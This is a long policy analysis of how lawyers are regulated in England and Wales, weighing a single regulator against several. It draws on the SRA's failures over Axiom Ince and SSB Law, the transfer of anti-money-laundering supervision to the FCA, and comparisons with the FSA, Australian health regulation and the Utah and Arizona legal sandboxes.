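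The Panel also argues that small regulators can't afford to do the job properly. A study it commissioned from London Economics in 2023 found that consumer research was too expensive for bodies with limited budgets. A survey that costs £100,000 works out at about 60p for each person the SRA regulates and about £140 for each costs lawyer. But regulators can share research, and the LSB already surveys the public's legal needs with the Law Society. The study also found that regulators sometimes didn't know about research that others had already done, a problem that better coordination could fix.

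A public information service has been much harder to coordinate. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, recommended a single place where people could check whether a lawyer was regulated and what protection they would have. Ten years later, two tools reached public testing on a website called Legal Choices. Sarah Russell, a member of the Justice Committee who had practised as a solicitor for nearly 14 years, said at a hearing in April 2026 that she had never heard of the site.

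The Panel blames the delay on the need to combine data from eight regulators. But the SRA held the records of about four-fifths of lawyers, so its data alone would have been enough for a useful first version. The Panel has also blamed the LSB for delegating the project without supervising it properly. A decade is far too long, but the delay may be due as much to nobody being in charge as to the number of regulators.

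The *Mazur* case is better evidence that having several regulators can cause confusion. In September 2025 the High Court ruled that staff without authorisation could not conduct litigation, even under a lawyer's supervision. Many firms had relied on the opposite assumption for years. According to the Consumer Panel, the eight regulators then issued eight different guidance notes. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in March 2026. A single regulator would have given everyone the same advice in the meantime, but that advice might have been wrong, and the Act would have been just as unclear.

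Competition for firms is the Panel's most serious concern. The Panel cites the conveyancers' council's advertisements for firms and its supervision of referral fees. After a BBC investigation into estate agents who steered buyers towards preferred conveyancers, the council reviewed 12 of the practices it regulates, found referral arrangements at all 12, and acknowledged a "potential regulatory blind spot". This shows weak supervision, but it doesn't show that competition caused it. It would help to know whether the SRA, which has much less to gain from attracting a few more conveyancing firms, supervised the same arrangements among solicitors any more closely.

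The legal academic Stephen Mayson had also proposed a single regulator in his *Independent Review of Legal Services Regulation* (2020). He considered the list of reserved activities arbitrary and largely a product of history. Under his proposal, regulation would depend on the activity and its risks, regardless of the provider's professional title.

Mayson proposed two changes, and the first doesn't strictly require the second. The LSB's chief executive, Richard Orpin, told the Justice Committee that the LSB can already recommend changes to the reserved activities without a new Act. But regulators organised by professional title have no obvious way to divide among themselves the services provided by people or software without a title, so it makes sense to consider the two changes together.

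### Specialist knowledge and independence from government

The Bar Council opposes a merger. Its chair, Kirsty Brimelow, wants to preserve the expertise of specialist regulators and says the public has a high level of confidence in professional titles (Rose, 2026, *Mixed response to government review of legal services regulation*). Most barristers are self-employed, and their rules differ from other lawyers'. Under the cab-rank rule, for example, a barrister generally has to accept a suitable case however unpopular the client is. Someone who judges barristers' conduct needs to understand why such rules exist.

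The Consumer Panel replies that a specialist division of a single regulator could have the same knowledge. It adds that 18% of barristers are employees, many of whom do much the same work as employed solicitors. It also points to the BSB's record. In 2025 the LSB gave the BSB red ratings for leadership and operational delivery. Baroness Harriet Harman's separate review of barristers' conduct described a "culture of denial" about bullying and harassment. Junior barristers had waited years for decisions on their complaints.

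The BSB's failings undermine the claim that a separate specialist regulator naturally does better, but they don't show that a division within a larger body would do better, especially since the SRA has also failed badly and would supply most of that body's staff and systems.

Barristers have another reason to be wary of a single regulator. Lawyers sue the government and defend people it prosecutes, so they need a regulator that ministers can't use against them. The BSB's director general made this argument, among others, in 2023. The Lord Chancellor appoints the LSB's chair, but the LSB can't intervene in an individual lawyer's case. If ministers appointed a single regulator's board in the same way, they would be one step closer to decisions about who may practise.

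The Panel's proposed regulator would be independent of the professional bodies, but not necessarily of ministers. Keeping eight regulators might not protect barristers either, because a government that wanted to put pressure on them would need to influence only the BSB. Who makes the appointments matters more than the number of regulators. Judges could appoint the board, or at least the people who decide serious cases, as the Master of the Rolls does for the solicitors' tribunal.

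Other professional bodies are less clearly opposed. CILEX says the framework is no longer fit for purpose. The Law Society's president wanted the LSB to concentrate on oversight but, as Rose notes, took no position on the wider review. The recorded complaints from smaller regulators are mostly about the LSB. People from across the sector told the Ministry of Justice review that the LSB's performance assessments were especially burdensome for small or specialised bodies, and many regulators objected to policies that treated every profession alike.

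In 2023 the LSB's then chief executive, Matthew Hill, suggested merging just the SRA and the BSB. The combined body would cover about nine in ten lawyers. The Consumer Panel would welcome this only as a first step, because six regulators would remain outside it. Conveyancing firms could also still choose their regulator, so the merger would not address the Panel's worry about competition.

### Axiom Ince, SSB Law and PM Law

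The strongest public pressure for reform comes from the failures of law firms that the SRA regulated. Axiom Ince, which had grown quickly by buying other firms, collapsed in October 2023 with more than £60 million of clients' money missing. As the Consumer Panel recounts, two firms with similar growth strategies had already failed, and SRA staff had raised concerns. The SRA found a shortfall in July 2023 but took action against three individuals and left the firm open. Another £36 million disappeared before the SRA closed the firm three months later. An independent review commissioned by the LSB concluded that the SRA had enough money, staff and legal power to act.

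SSB Law ran claims over cavity wall insulation for thousands of clients on no-win, no-fee terms. It went into administration in January 2024 owing more than £200 million. (The Panel's summary describes this as consumers' debt, but its fuller account makes clear that the firm owed it.) Many clients then faced demands for legal costs that the firm had assured them they would never have to pay. Over about five years from the start of 2019, the SRA received more than 100 reports about the firm. It repeatedly treated complaints about the firm's conduct as complaints about service and sent people to the Legal Ombudsman. The SRA still failed to act after an investigation in April 2023 found that SSB owed £128 million to the companies funding its cases and was borrowing more to service its existing debts.

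In February 2026 the SRA stepped in at another firm, PM Law. Solicitors Journal's *SRA releases review into handling of PM Law* reports that a review by the law firm Jenner & Block found that the SRA had not brought its information together. Senior SRA staff made decisions with incomplete data, and a lack of capacity slowed the response.

The SRA was responsible for Axiom Ince, SSB and PM Law, and it didn't need information from another frontline regulator to see the warnings it missed. At PM Law, the information was scattered inside the SRA itself. The Consumer Panel presents Axiom Ince and SSB as results of fragmentation, with no single body able to see the whole picture, but it also writes that they exposed failures by "a single frontline regulator", which fits the evidence better.

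The SSB case provides some evidence of fragmentation, but the division was between the SRA and the ombudsman. Merging the eight regulators would not remove that division unless the new body also took over complaints, as the Panel recommends. Even then, its staff would have to recognise a pattern in more than 100 reports, and the SRA failed to do that with reports it had already received.

These failures don't prove that the SRA is worse than the other regulators either. It regulates about four-fifths of the lawyers, so if failures occurred in proportion to the number of lawyers regulated, there would be about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of all three happening under the SRA. The true chance is probably higher, because solicitors' firms hold a great deal of client money and barristers don't hold any.

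They do show that a very large regulator can miss obvious warnings for years. Taking over the other seven regulators' lawyers would increase the number the SRA regulates by less than a quarter, so the merger would add little to its economies of scale. The Panel itself accepts that a single regulator would not guarantee success, and cites the water regulator Ofwat as a cautionary example.

### What the LSB did about the SRA

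The LSB published its 2024 assessment of the SRA after both Axiom Ince and SSB had collapsed, and still found that the SRA met the standards examined. Orpin told the Justice Committee that the LSB had recorded doubts in the report about the SRA's approach to risk and enforcement. The assessment did not cover operational delivery, where the worst problems were. The LSB assessed operational delivery in 2025 and rated it "insufficient". The Ministry of Justice review concluded that the LSB's assessment had not adequately signalled how serious the problems were.

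Orpin said that the LSB would in future draw on a wider range of evidence instead of relying only on assurances from the regulators' boards. Relying on those assurances was a weakness because a board that doesn't know its staff are mishandling complaints can't report the problem. A second layer of supervision then repeats the first layer's mistakes, just as three regulators using the same faulty test would all make the same mistakes.

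The LSB eventually became much tougher. In May 2025 it used a section of the Act for the first time to issue legally binding directions to the SRA on matters such as risk, supervision and the sale and merger of firms. In March 2026 it publicly censured the SRA over SSB and ordered it to publish performance targets. It also obtained undertakings from the BSB to deal with complaints faster.

The SRA has carried out many of the required steps without clear evidence that clients are safer. Berkeley Partnership, a consultancy, checked the SRA's compliance with the directions. Solicitors Journal reports that the SRA had fully met 80% of the 60 steps in its action plan. But the SRA intervened at PM Law nine months after the directions, and the reviewers there found weaknesses similar to those at Axiom Ince. The two firms' failures together cost about £100 million of client money, according to Solicitors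 Journal's *LSB calls for stronger SRA action*. The LSB has kept the directions in force and plans further targets.

Sir Ashley Fox, a member of the Justice Committee, asked Orpin whether Parliament or the Ministry of Justice could supervise the SRA more cheaply. Orpin replied that the LSB can act on failures without waiting for legislation. The LSB commissioned the reviews of Axiom Ince and SSB and forced the SRA to respond, which is some evidence that an overseer is useful. But a ministry could probably have commissioned them too, and the LSB did so only after clients had lost their money.

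According to the Consumer Panel, the BSB, the second-largest of the eight frontline regulators, had the worst LSB ratings in both 2023 and 2025, which gives little support to the idea that the smallest regulators perform worst. The ratings are only weak evidence that the smaller regulators perform well, however, because people across the sector told the Ministry of Justice review that the LSB has limited understanding of what those regulators do. The conveyancers' council found the gap in its supervision of referral fees only after a television programme drew attention to the problem.

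### Reforming the LSB or replacing the system

Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, led the Ministry of Justice review. He concluded in July 2026 that the LSB had "lost its way", spreading its work across nine legal objectives and spending too much time on policy that others were better placed to handle. The Law Society said the LSB tended to follow rather than lead, while the Bar Council said it exceeded its powers.

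Lloyd proposed that the LSB put most of its resources into supervising the regulators and separate enforcement from its work on getting them to cooperate. He expected it to do this within its existing budget. The Consumer Panel's chair, Tom Hayhoe, disagrees that priorities are the main problem, because he thinks no body with fewer than 50 staff could oversee such a divided system. The SSB case gives Lloyd some support, because spotting 100 mishandled reports depends more on access to the SRA's files than on a large staff. Hayhoe's objection is stronger when applied to the LSB's whole workload, which includes seven other regulators and an ombudsman with a growing backlog.

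The Legal Services Board (2026) accepted its share of responsibility for failing to protect consumers and promised to separate oversight from policy work. Lloyd could not recommend a new structure under his terms of reference, so he asked the ministry to carry out a comprehensive review and develop a new framework by 2029. He noted some support for fewer regulators. The Law Gazette reports that the CMA called for "wholesale reform" of the Act in 2020, and that the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, initially described legislative reform as a subject for "another day".

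In November, the ministry accepted Lloyd's recommendations and agreed to a comprehensive review, but would not commit to the 2029 date, according to Barrister Magazine's *Government orders comprehensive review of legal services* (2026). The ministry wants consumer protection to be central, and wants regulators to keep their operational independence while becoming more accountable for results.

Two weeks later the Justice Committee said that a single regulator could simplify the system and might focus better on risks to consumers. The committee blamed part of the present trouble on "an underpowered oversight regulator" (Rose, 2026, *Justice committee backs major legal regulation reform*). A single legal regulator would still share supervision of law firms with the Financial Conduct Authority, which the government plans to make responsible for overseeing their money-laundering controls.

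Ministers will set out their approach to the comprehensive review in 2027, according to *Government English law strategy highlights legal regulation review* (Rose, 2026). They have not committed to a single regulator. Even under Lloyd's timetable, a new framework would not have arrived until the next Parliament, so the LSB will probably have to make the present arrangement work for several more years.

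## Merging many regulators into one: anti-money-laundering supervision and earlier mergers

Ministers have chosen the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, to check that lawyers and accountants throughout the UK guard against money laundering, the disguising of criminal money as lawful income. The FCA will take over this job from 22 professional bodies and HMRC, the tax authority. Ministers have not decided whether lawyers in England and Wales should have a single regulator for all their work.

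Criminals can seldom move large sums without professional help. RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead?* (2026), a commentary from a security think tank, gives the example of a sanctioned oligarch whose London townhouse is sold through an offshore company. An agent registers the company, a solicitor handles the sale and an accountant keeps the books. The Money Laundering Regulations require such firms to check who their clients are and assess the risk. Clients with criminal money want to avoid these checks, so having a strict supervisor won't help a firm win their business.

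### Twenty-two bodies and an overseer

Nine of the professional bodies supervise lawyers and 13 supervise accountants. HMRC supervises accountants who belong to no professional body, along with many of the agents who set up companies. The law does not protect the title "accountant", so an accountant who dislikes their professional body can leave it, register with HMRC and carry on working, which a barrister can't do. Accountants therefore have something close to competing regulators, while most lawyers are assigned one.

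In 2018 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, found weaknesses in how the UK supervised professionals. The same year, the government set up the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) inside the FCA. OPBAS oversees the 22 bodies but, like the Legal Services Board, does not supervise firms.

OPBAS's first report, in 2019, found that nearly a quarter of the bodies did no anti-money-laundering supervision and about four-fifths lacked proper governance for it. Alison Barker, then an FCA director, said that many accountancy bodies and smaller bodies cared more about representing their members than supervising them. Some didn't believe their members handled criminal money, and others feared that members would leave if they came under scrutiny. Opponents of competing regulators predict this fear, though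 the fear alone doesn't show how many members would have left.

Later reports focused less on whether the bodies had the right arrangements and more on whether those arrangements worked. In 2021 OPBAS found that 81% of the bodies had no effective risk-based approach, meaning one that concentrates on the firms most exposed to money laundering. Its reports in 2023 and 2024 found no body fully effective in every area. In March 2026 the FCA said the bodies "lack the teeth" to deter firms from breaking the rules, according to O'Donoghue in *FCA to become UK's primary AML regulator by 'end of 2028'*.

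These percentages give a body with a few hundred members the same weight as the SRA, so they don't show what share of firms had poor supervision. They also come from OPBAS, an office inside the FCA, and the FCA is taking over the supervision. But OPBAS had reached similar conclusions for years before the government chose the FCA, and FATF had found weaknesses independently.

OPBAS could recommend that the Treasury remove a failing body from its role, but this threat was not very convincing because nobody was ready to take over supervising the body's firms at short notice. Lawyers had no default supervisor like HMRC.

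### The four options

In 2023 the Treasury consulted on four ways to reform the system. Its *Reform of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Supervision Regime* (2025) summarises the 95 responses and announces the government's choice.

The mildest option, "OPBAS+", would have kept all 22 bodies and given OPBAS more power over them, possibly including the power to make rules and impose fines. Supporters said the bodies were already improving and this would be the cheapest and quickest reform. Critics replied that it would leave the system as divided as before, and that the weakest bodies might not improve much whatever OPBAS did. Some doubted that fines would work, because the bodies would probably pass the cost on to the firms they supervised.

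Another option was to give the work to a few existing professional bodies. This could have removed the weakest supervisors and given the rest enough money to invest in technology, while keeping much of the bodies' knowledge of their professions. But a body for all accountants might understand tax advisers less well than their own institute did. The remaining bodies would also have needed new legal powers over firms outside their membership. And if one of them failed, even fewer bodies would have been available to replace it.

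The third option was a single public supervisor for lawyers, accountants and company agents. Supporters expected it to treat similar firms consistently, punish breaches more firmly and stop firms from seeking out a more lenient supervisor. They also thought the police would share intelligence more readily with a public body, though some questioned this. Opponents feared that it would not understand the professions and would give firms an extra regulator to deal with.

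The most ambitious option would have put every regulated business, including banks and casinos, under the new supervisor, which could then have compared risks across the whole economy. Few respondents supported this option, which would have taken banks away from the FCA with little reason to think a new body would supervise them better.

Respondents from law and accountancy mostly preferred OPBAS+, while financial firms, public bodies and campaign groups mostly preferred a single supervisor for the professions. Because the professional bodies stood to lose part of their role and financial firms already had a public supervisor, the number of responses for each option is a poor guide to its merits.

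In October 2025 the government chose the third option and gave supervision to the FCA instead of creating a new body. The FCA will supervise about 60,000 more firms. The decision changes both who controls supervision and how many supervisors there are, so if results improve, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible. Public control was not enough by itself, since HMRC is a public body and some respondents questioned whether it gave money laundering enough priority.

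### Sending inspectors where the risk is

The Treasury's best argument for a merger is that a single supervisor can send its staff to the riskiest firms in any profession. Suppose two professional bodies each supervise 1,000 firms and can inspect 50 a year. One has 100 high-risk firms and the other has ten. Even if both prioritise perfectly, the first inspects only 50 of its high-risk firms, while the second inspects all ten of its own and spends its other 40 inspections on lower-risk firms. Together they reach 60 of the 110 high-risk firms. A merged supervisor with the same 100 inspections could reach 100 of them.

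This gain depends on recognising the high-risk firms. If the merged supervisor loses the old bodies' knowledge and only half of its visits go to high-risk firms, it will reach 50 of them. To do better than the two specialists, it needs more than 60% of its visits to go to high-risk firms. The true threshold is probably lower, because real specialists don't choose perfectly, and OPBAS's findings suggest that many chose badly.

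RUSI's *Unfinished Business* similarly says of the FCA that a risk-based approach works only if the supervisor understands the firms it supervises. It also reports that no country has achieved "high" effectiveness in supervising lawyers, accountants and similar businesses in FATF's latest round of evaluations. Singapore has achieved the next grade, "substantial", and most others are only "moderate", so the UK has no proven model to copy.

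### One supervisor becomes two

The reform will give the police one anti-money-laundering supervisor to deal with instead of 23, but it will also leave most of the firms involved with overlapping regulators. The SRA now oversees both a solicitors' firm's professional conduct and its checks against money laundering. After the transfer, the SRA will still oversee conduct but the FCA will oversee the checks, so a typical law firm will have two regulators instead of one.

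Many firms fear that both regulators will investigate and punish them for the same mistake. Some wanted a legal rule on which regulator takes priority. HM Treasury's *Anti-Money Laundering/Counter Terrorist-Financing (AML/CTF) Supervision Reform* (June 2026) rejects this and promises a legal duty to cooperate and share information instead. Cooperation will matter for clients too. If the FCA withdraws a conveyancing firm's registration, for example, the firm's other regulator may have to step in to protect people in the middle of buying a house.

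The FCA will also test whether owners and managers of legal and accountancy firms are "fit and proper", which covers their honesty, competence and record of following the rules. Solicitors object that the SRA already does similar checks. The government expects the FCA to use existing checks where it can, but will not require it to accept them. That seems reasonable, since the FCA would otherwise inherit the mistakes of the bodies it is replacing. It also means that the FCA could reject a firm's new partner whom the SRA has approved.

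Splitting the work may lose information as well as duplicate effort. An SRA inspector looking into missing client money might notice signs of money laundering, and an FCA inspector checking for money laundering might notice that client money is missing. Each will have to pass the warning to the other organisation. Opponents therefore argued that the reform would only move the information-sharing problem, because the FCA would still need to exchange intelligence with all 22 bodies. But a single organisation can also fail to connect its own warnings, as the SRA did with PM Law.

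The fear of losing sector knowledge is strongest among small firms. Baroness Kramer told the House of Lords in June that small firms relied on professional bodies for education, helplines and "hand-holding", and that the FCA had no significant history of supervising very small firms (Tax Adviser, *Amendments probe AML supervision changes*, 2026). In *Square Pegs, Round Holes* (2026), the solicitor John Binns doubts that the FCA's methods will suit lawyers, because banks produce large amounts of measurable data, whereas evidence about solicitors' work is more varied and harder to quantify. Ministers promise that the FCA will develop specialist expertise, including in Scots law, and will not treat every firm alike.

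A related worry is that the FCA may lack the capacity for the job. It registers some businesses only for money-laundering supervision. According to Freeths' *Unregulated Does Not Mean Unsupervised* (2026), the FCA sent information requests to 300 of these in late 2025 and about 900 more in 2026, and said it had then contacted all of them. It will soon have to supervise about 50 times that many professional firms. The Treasury has promised money to prepare, and the FCA can build on its experience with banks and OPBAS, but it will still need to recruit people who understand small legal and accountancy practices, many of whom now work for the bodies that are losing their supervisory role.

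Lawyers also worried about legal privilege, which lets clients keep certain communications with their lawyers confidential. CILEx Regulation, which supervises legal executives, reports that the existing protections will stay and that the FCA will not be able to demand privileged information. Some lawyers feared political interference from a public supervisor. The government replied that the Treasury cannot intervene in the FCA's supervision of firms. Binns accepts that the FCA is formally independent but warns that it may still follow the government's priorities.

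Firms' fees will cover the FCA's running costs, as they do for the present supervisors. But firms will still pay their professional bodies, which may not cut their fees by as much as the FCA charges. Kramer complained that the FCA seemed to want those bodies to keep providing guidance for free. If the bodies pass that cost on to members, firms will pay the FCA for supervision and their old supervisor for guidance.

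Nobody seems to have calculated the total cost of the move from one supervisor to two. Legal Futures' *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028* (2026) reports that Lord Vaux called the government's impact assessment "almost laughably poor" on this point. The minister, Lord Pitt-Watson, knew of no calculation of the cost, though he didn't expect it to be materially greater. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) had rated the assessment "fit for purpose", but that rating was for the whole Financial Services and Markets Bill, which covers much more than this transfer. Across 60,000 firms, every extra £6 million a year would cost the average firm £100, which might matter to a bookkeeper working alone but hardly to a large accountancy practice.

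The Bill reached the House of Lords in May 2026, and MPs gave it a second reading on 10 November. It still has to pass through Parliament, and further regulations will then set out the details. The government expects the FCA to start supervising the first professional firms before the end of 2028 and all of them by mid-2030. OPBAS will close when the transfer is complete.

### The Financial Services Authority

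The FCA is the product of an earlier merger that the government later undid. In the early 1990s, the Securities and Investments Board, a public-interest body, oversaw several self-regulating organisations for investment firms. The Bank of England supervised banks, and a government department supervised insurers. Under this system, investment firms sold private pensions to many people who would have been better off in their employers' schemes. More than a million later received compensation, which cost the industry over £10 billion.

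In May 1997 the new Labour government announced that it would merge these regulators into what became the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA took over banking supervision in 1998 but gained its full powers only in December 2001. A firm that sold both investments and insurance could then deal with one regulator. Customers also gained a single ombudsman and a single compensation scheme for most financial complaints, much as the Legal Services Consumer Panel now wants for lawyers' clients.

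The FSA did badly in the banking crisis. Customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in September 2007. The FSA's own auditors found that it had scheduled full assessments of the bank three years apart, the longest interval it allowed, and that responsibility for supervising the bank had passed between three department heads. In a later report on the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA found that only one of the 61 major topics its own board had discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the financial soundness of banks.

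The figure for the board's agenda points to a danger in mergers. A body with a wide remit has to decide how its leaders spend their time, and customer complaints may take attention away from a remote risk of collapse. A separate banking supervisor would have had banks on its agenda. But the Bank of England missed serious trouble at the banks BCCI and Barings before the merger, and the United States had several banking regulators when Washington Mutual failed. The FSA's failure is therefore evidence against assuming that a merger improves supervision, but it is much weaker evidence that the merger caused the crisis.

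In 2013 the government divided the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, now checks whether banks and insurers can withstand losses, and the FCA oversees how they treat customers. Large banks answer to both. According to the National Audit Office, the two regulators together cost about a quarter more in their first year than the FSA had in its last. Some of the increase probably reflected closer supervision after the crisis, which a single regulator would also have had to pay for.

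### Australia's health professions

In 2010 Australia merged its health regulators across states but kept the professions separate. A national scheme replaced more than 80 state and territory boards that registered health workers with ten national boards, one for each profession, and a shared agency, the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra). Doctors still set doctors' standards through a board that includes members of the public, but Ahpra's staff keep the register and investigate complaints for all the boards. More professions have since joined, and there are now 15 boards for 16 professions.

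The state governments agreed to the scheme in March 2008, which left little more than two years to prepare, and the start was rough. In 2011, a Senate committee heard from health workers who had never received renewal notices and whose registration had lapsed. Some could not work, through no fault of their own, and patients had appointments cancelled. These failures came mostly from problems with records and staffing rather than from the idea of a national register.

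The scheme closed an important gap by letting nurses and doctors register once for the whole country and making any restriction on their practice apply in every state. It is much harder to tell whether patients are safer, because the old boards kept different records and no similar group of Australian states stayed outside the scheme for comparison. Complaints handling remained divided. New South Wales kept its own system from the start, and Queensland created a Health Ombudsman in 2014 after reviews criticised how regulators had dealt with complaints about doctors there.

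An independent review by Kim Snowball in 2014 recommended merging nine boards with light workloads into one, and estimated that this would save about A$11 million a year. Health ministers declined. The boards already shared an agency, Ahpra, which provided many of the savings of a merger, and saving more would have meant giving up separate boards that the professions valued. English legal regulators could similarly share a register, investigators and a compensation fund while keeping their separate rules.

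### Insolvency practitioners

The UK government came to a different decision about insolvency practitioners, who take control of failed businesses and share out what is left among creditors. Roughly 1,500 practitioners each hold a licence from one of four professional bodies and can choose which one. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, oversees those bodies. In December 2021 the government proposed making the agency the single regulator, which would license and discipline practitioners itself.

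The government dropped the proposal in September 2023, at least for the time being. Many practitioners and professional bodies had objected to the cost, the loss of expertise and a conflict of interest. The Insolvency Service employs official receivers, who handle insolvencies, so it would have regulated people doing work similar to its own. The government decided to strengthen the existing system instead. It planned to regulate insolvency firms as well as individuals, and kept open the possibility of a single regulator if the professional bodies did not improve.

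Differences between the two cases help explain the two decisions. Merging four insolvency bodies offered less benefit than merging 22 anti-money-laundering supervisors, and the proposed insolvency regulator had a conflict of interest that the FCA does not have. On money laundering, the government also had years of critical OPBAS reports and another FATF evaluation due in 2027. But the transfer to the FCA will still divide the supervision of insolvency practitioners, who will keep their present licensing bodies while the FCA takes over checks against money laundering.

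### The cost of the years in between

Mergers take long enough for the old regulators to do a lot of harm or good after they learn they will lose the work.

| Reform | Decision announced | Fully in operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the FSA | May 1997 | December 2001 | 4½ years |
| Australia's health scheme | March 2008 | October 2010 | 2½ years |
| Division of the FSA | June 2010 | April 2013 | Nearly 3 years |
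| Transfer to the FCA | October 2025 | Mid-2030 (planned) | Nearly 5 years |

The transfer to the FCA is the slowest, and it followed more than two years of consultation. During the wait, the professional bodies have little reason to invest in better systems for money-laundering supervision, and their specialists have an incentive to look for other jobs. Respondents to the Treasury raised both dangers, but almost all of them opposed giving OPBAS more powers during the transition. The government agreed that OPBAS's existing powers were enough. OPBAS must therefore maintain standards at bodies it has judged inadequate for years, and the threat of losing the work no longer motivates them because they will lose it anyway.

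A faster transfer would shorten this period but leave less time to move records and train staff, two tasks that Australia handled badly. The FCA can reduce the danger by moving firms in stages. If it takes the riskiest firms first, they will spend less time under weakened supervisors, but the FCA will handle its hardest cases while it is still learning the work.

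## Adaptability: whether one regulator or several learns faster

The FCA will not supervise all the law and accountancy firms it is taking over until mid-2030, and money launderers will probably have changed their methods by then. A regulatory system's *adaptability* is how soon and how well it changes its rules and methods when risks or practices change. Somebody has to notice a new risk, try a response, judge whether it worked, and spread it if it did. A system that does three of these well may still learn nothing. For example, if nobody measures a trial's results, regulators won't know whether to copy it.

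### What one body does better, and what several do

A regulator often has to see several similar cases before it notices a risk. Suppose a new kind of fraud leads to 12 complaints a year, and a regulator investigates once it has seen five alike. A single regulator would investigate, but four regulators with three complaints each would not unless they shared information. A single regulator can also spread the cost of specialist staff over more firms. But someone still has to recognise the pattern, which the SRA failed to do with SSB Law.

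Several regulators can try different responses at once, and a bold one can act while the rest hesitate. The American judge Louis Brandeis made this argument for federalism in 1932, writing that a state could serve as a laboratory without risk to the rest of the country. But the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that each state has a reason to wait for another to go first, because a state that experiments suffers if the experiment fails, while others can copy a success without taking that risk.

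A single regulator can run experiments too. Gujarat's did so with environmental audits, and choosing plants at random gave a fairer comparison than separate regulators usually provide. Most single regulators change a rule for everyone. A good rule then takes effect everywhere at once, whereas eight legal regulators took ten years to bring a shared information service to public testing. But a bad rule spreads just as quickly, and no unaffected firms are left to show what would have happened without it.

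### Yardstick competition

The strongest argument for having several regulators is that their results can be compared. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Andrei Shleifer, 1985) makes this argument for firms with local monopolies. A government that pays each hospital whatever it spends gives hospitals no reason to save, and it may not know what an efficient hospital would spend. Shleifer's solution is to base each hospital's payment on the costs of the others.

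Suppose three similar hospitals spend £8,000, £9,000 and £13,000 on the same operation, and the government pays each the average cost of the other two. The most expensive hospital gets £8,500 and loses £4,500 on every operation. Spending more won't raise its payment, and it keeps every pound it saves. The government learns roughly what the operation should cost without needing to understand surgery.

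An oversight regulator could compare frontline regulators in the same way. If three of them settle a typical complaint in 20, 22 and 24 weeks, a fourth that takes 60 will struggle to argue that the work can't go faster. A single regulator that took 60 weeks could make that claim, and officials would have little evidence to test it against besides its own past record and the experience of other countries.

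Shleifer's argument requires the bodies to do similar work, or to differ in ways that the government can measure and allow for. The bodies must not collude, and the government must be willing to let a poor performer fail, a threat that OPBAS could not make convincingly. Above all, the government has to measure what the public cares about, because a regulator judged on how fast it settles complaints can improve its results by dismissing them.

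Building inspectors in England have competed for decades, but the government has learned very little about which ones do better work because it lacks reliable records to measure their performance.

### The first law firms with outside owners

Traditionally, only lawyers could own law firms. A law firm with owners or managers who aren't lawyers is called an *alternative business structure*. Supporters expect outside investors to pay for technology and cheaper services, while opponents fear that investors will press lawyers to put profit before clients.

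England and Wales allowed such firms under the Legal Services Act 2007, but each frontline regulator needed separate approval to license them. The small Council for Licensed Conveyancers was first, licensing a conveyancing firm, Premier Property Lawyers, in October 2011. The much larger SRA issued its first licences in March 2012, and the Bar Standards Board did not start until 2017. Having several regulators therefore let willing ones go ahead without waiting for the slowest, though all of them had needed Parliament to change the law.

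The smaller regulators were less well prepared to judge the results. Smedley (2011), in *The smaller approved regulators*, reviewed five of them for the Legal Services Board a few months before the first licence. They could not supply much of the data he asked for and had little or no organised contact with consumers, yet some planned to expand quickly. Smedley saw no immediate grave danger to clients, but he suggested the regulators could share functions and resources while keeping their separate identities. This would have left them free to try things and made it easier to find out what worked.

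### Utah and Arizona

Two neighbouring American states began similar experiments with different rules in 2020. According to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), Arizona repealed its ban on outside ownership and set up a licensing scheme. Utah created a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which approved businesses could have outside owners, use software or people who weren't lawyers to provide legal services, or do both.

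| | Utah | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised businesses, 2022 | 39 | 19 |
| Authorised businesses, April 2025 | 11 | 136 |
| Official record of problems to April 2025 | 20 complaints | Two firms disciplined |

The official complaint rate looks reassuringly low. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) counted 14 complaints about 76,216 services up to January 2024, or about one for every 5,400. Nine alleged one of the harms Utah was watching for, such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase.

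But clients who don't recognise bad legal work won't complain about it. Nobody knows what proportion of harmed clients complain, but if it were one in 100, nine complaints would mean 900 harmed clients, or 1.2% of the services. Cornett and colleagues call the data on quality "extremely limited". Utah's office had audited the quality of only three businesses, all with satisfactory results, and no equivalent data exist for ordinary law firms. Lawyers also provided about four-fifths of the services, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence about the safety of the newest part of the trial, the software and the staff who weren't lawyers.

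In early 2026 *The Arizona Republic* reported that clients, prosecutors and others had accused more than a dozen of Arizona's licensed firms of harming clients or breaking consumer protection law. The allegations included illegal automated calls and a scheme that exploited car accident victims in Alabama. The newspaper also found that several members of the committee that advises on licences earned money by counselling applicants.

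LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) contrasts this with a Stanford study that had found "remarkably little evidence of consumer harm". The study relied on official records, while the reporters interviewed clients and read court files, so both may be right. Natalie Knowlton, one of the study's authors, told LawNext that she had seen no data showing whether these firms harm clients more often than ordinary firms do. (Another author, Lucy Ricca, was the first head of Utah's sandbox office.)

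Taylor Bell's *ACJA Forum Comment* (2026) claims that the Arizona firms attract markedly fewer complaints per lawyer than traditional ones. Bell sits on the licensing committee and supports the scheme. The figures come from Arizona's state bar, but at least half of the licensed firms do business in other states. A client in Alabama may complain to the authorities there, or about the local lawyer who was passed the case by the Arizona firm. Either would make the Arizona firm's record look better than it should.

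The comparison between the two states also became unreliable because businesses could move. In 2024 Utah narrowed its sandbox to businesses that would do more for people in Utah who lacked legal help. Rocket Lawyer, an online legal company, got an Arizona licence a few months before it left Utah, and Esquire Law, another Utah participant, became active in Arizona. Utah's drop from 39 businesses to 11 shows that businesses preferred Arizona's rules. Bell treats it as proof that Utah's restrictions failed, but it doesn't show whether clients were better off under Arizona's rules.

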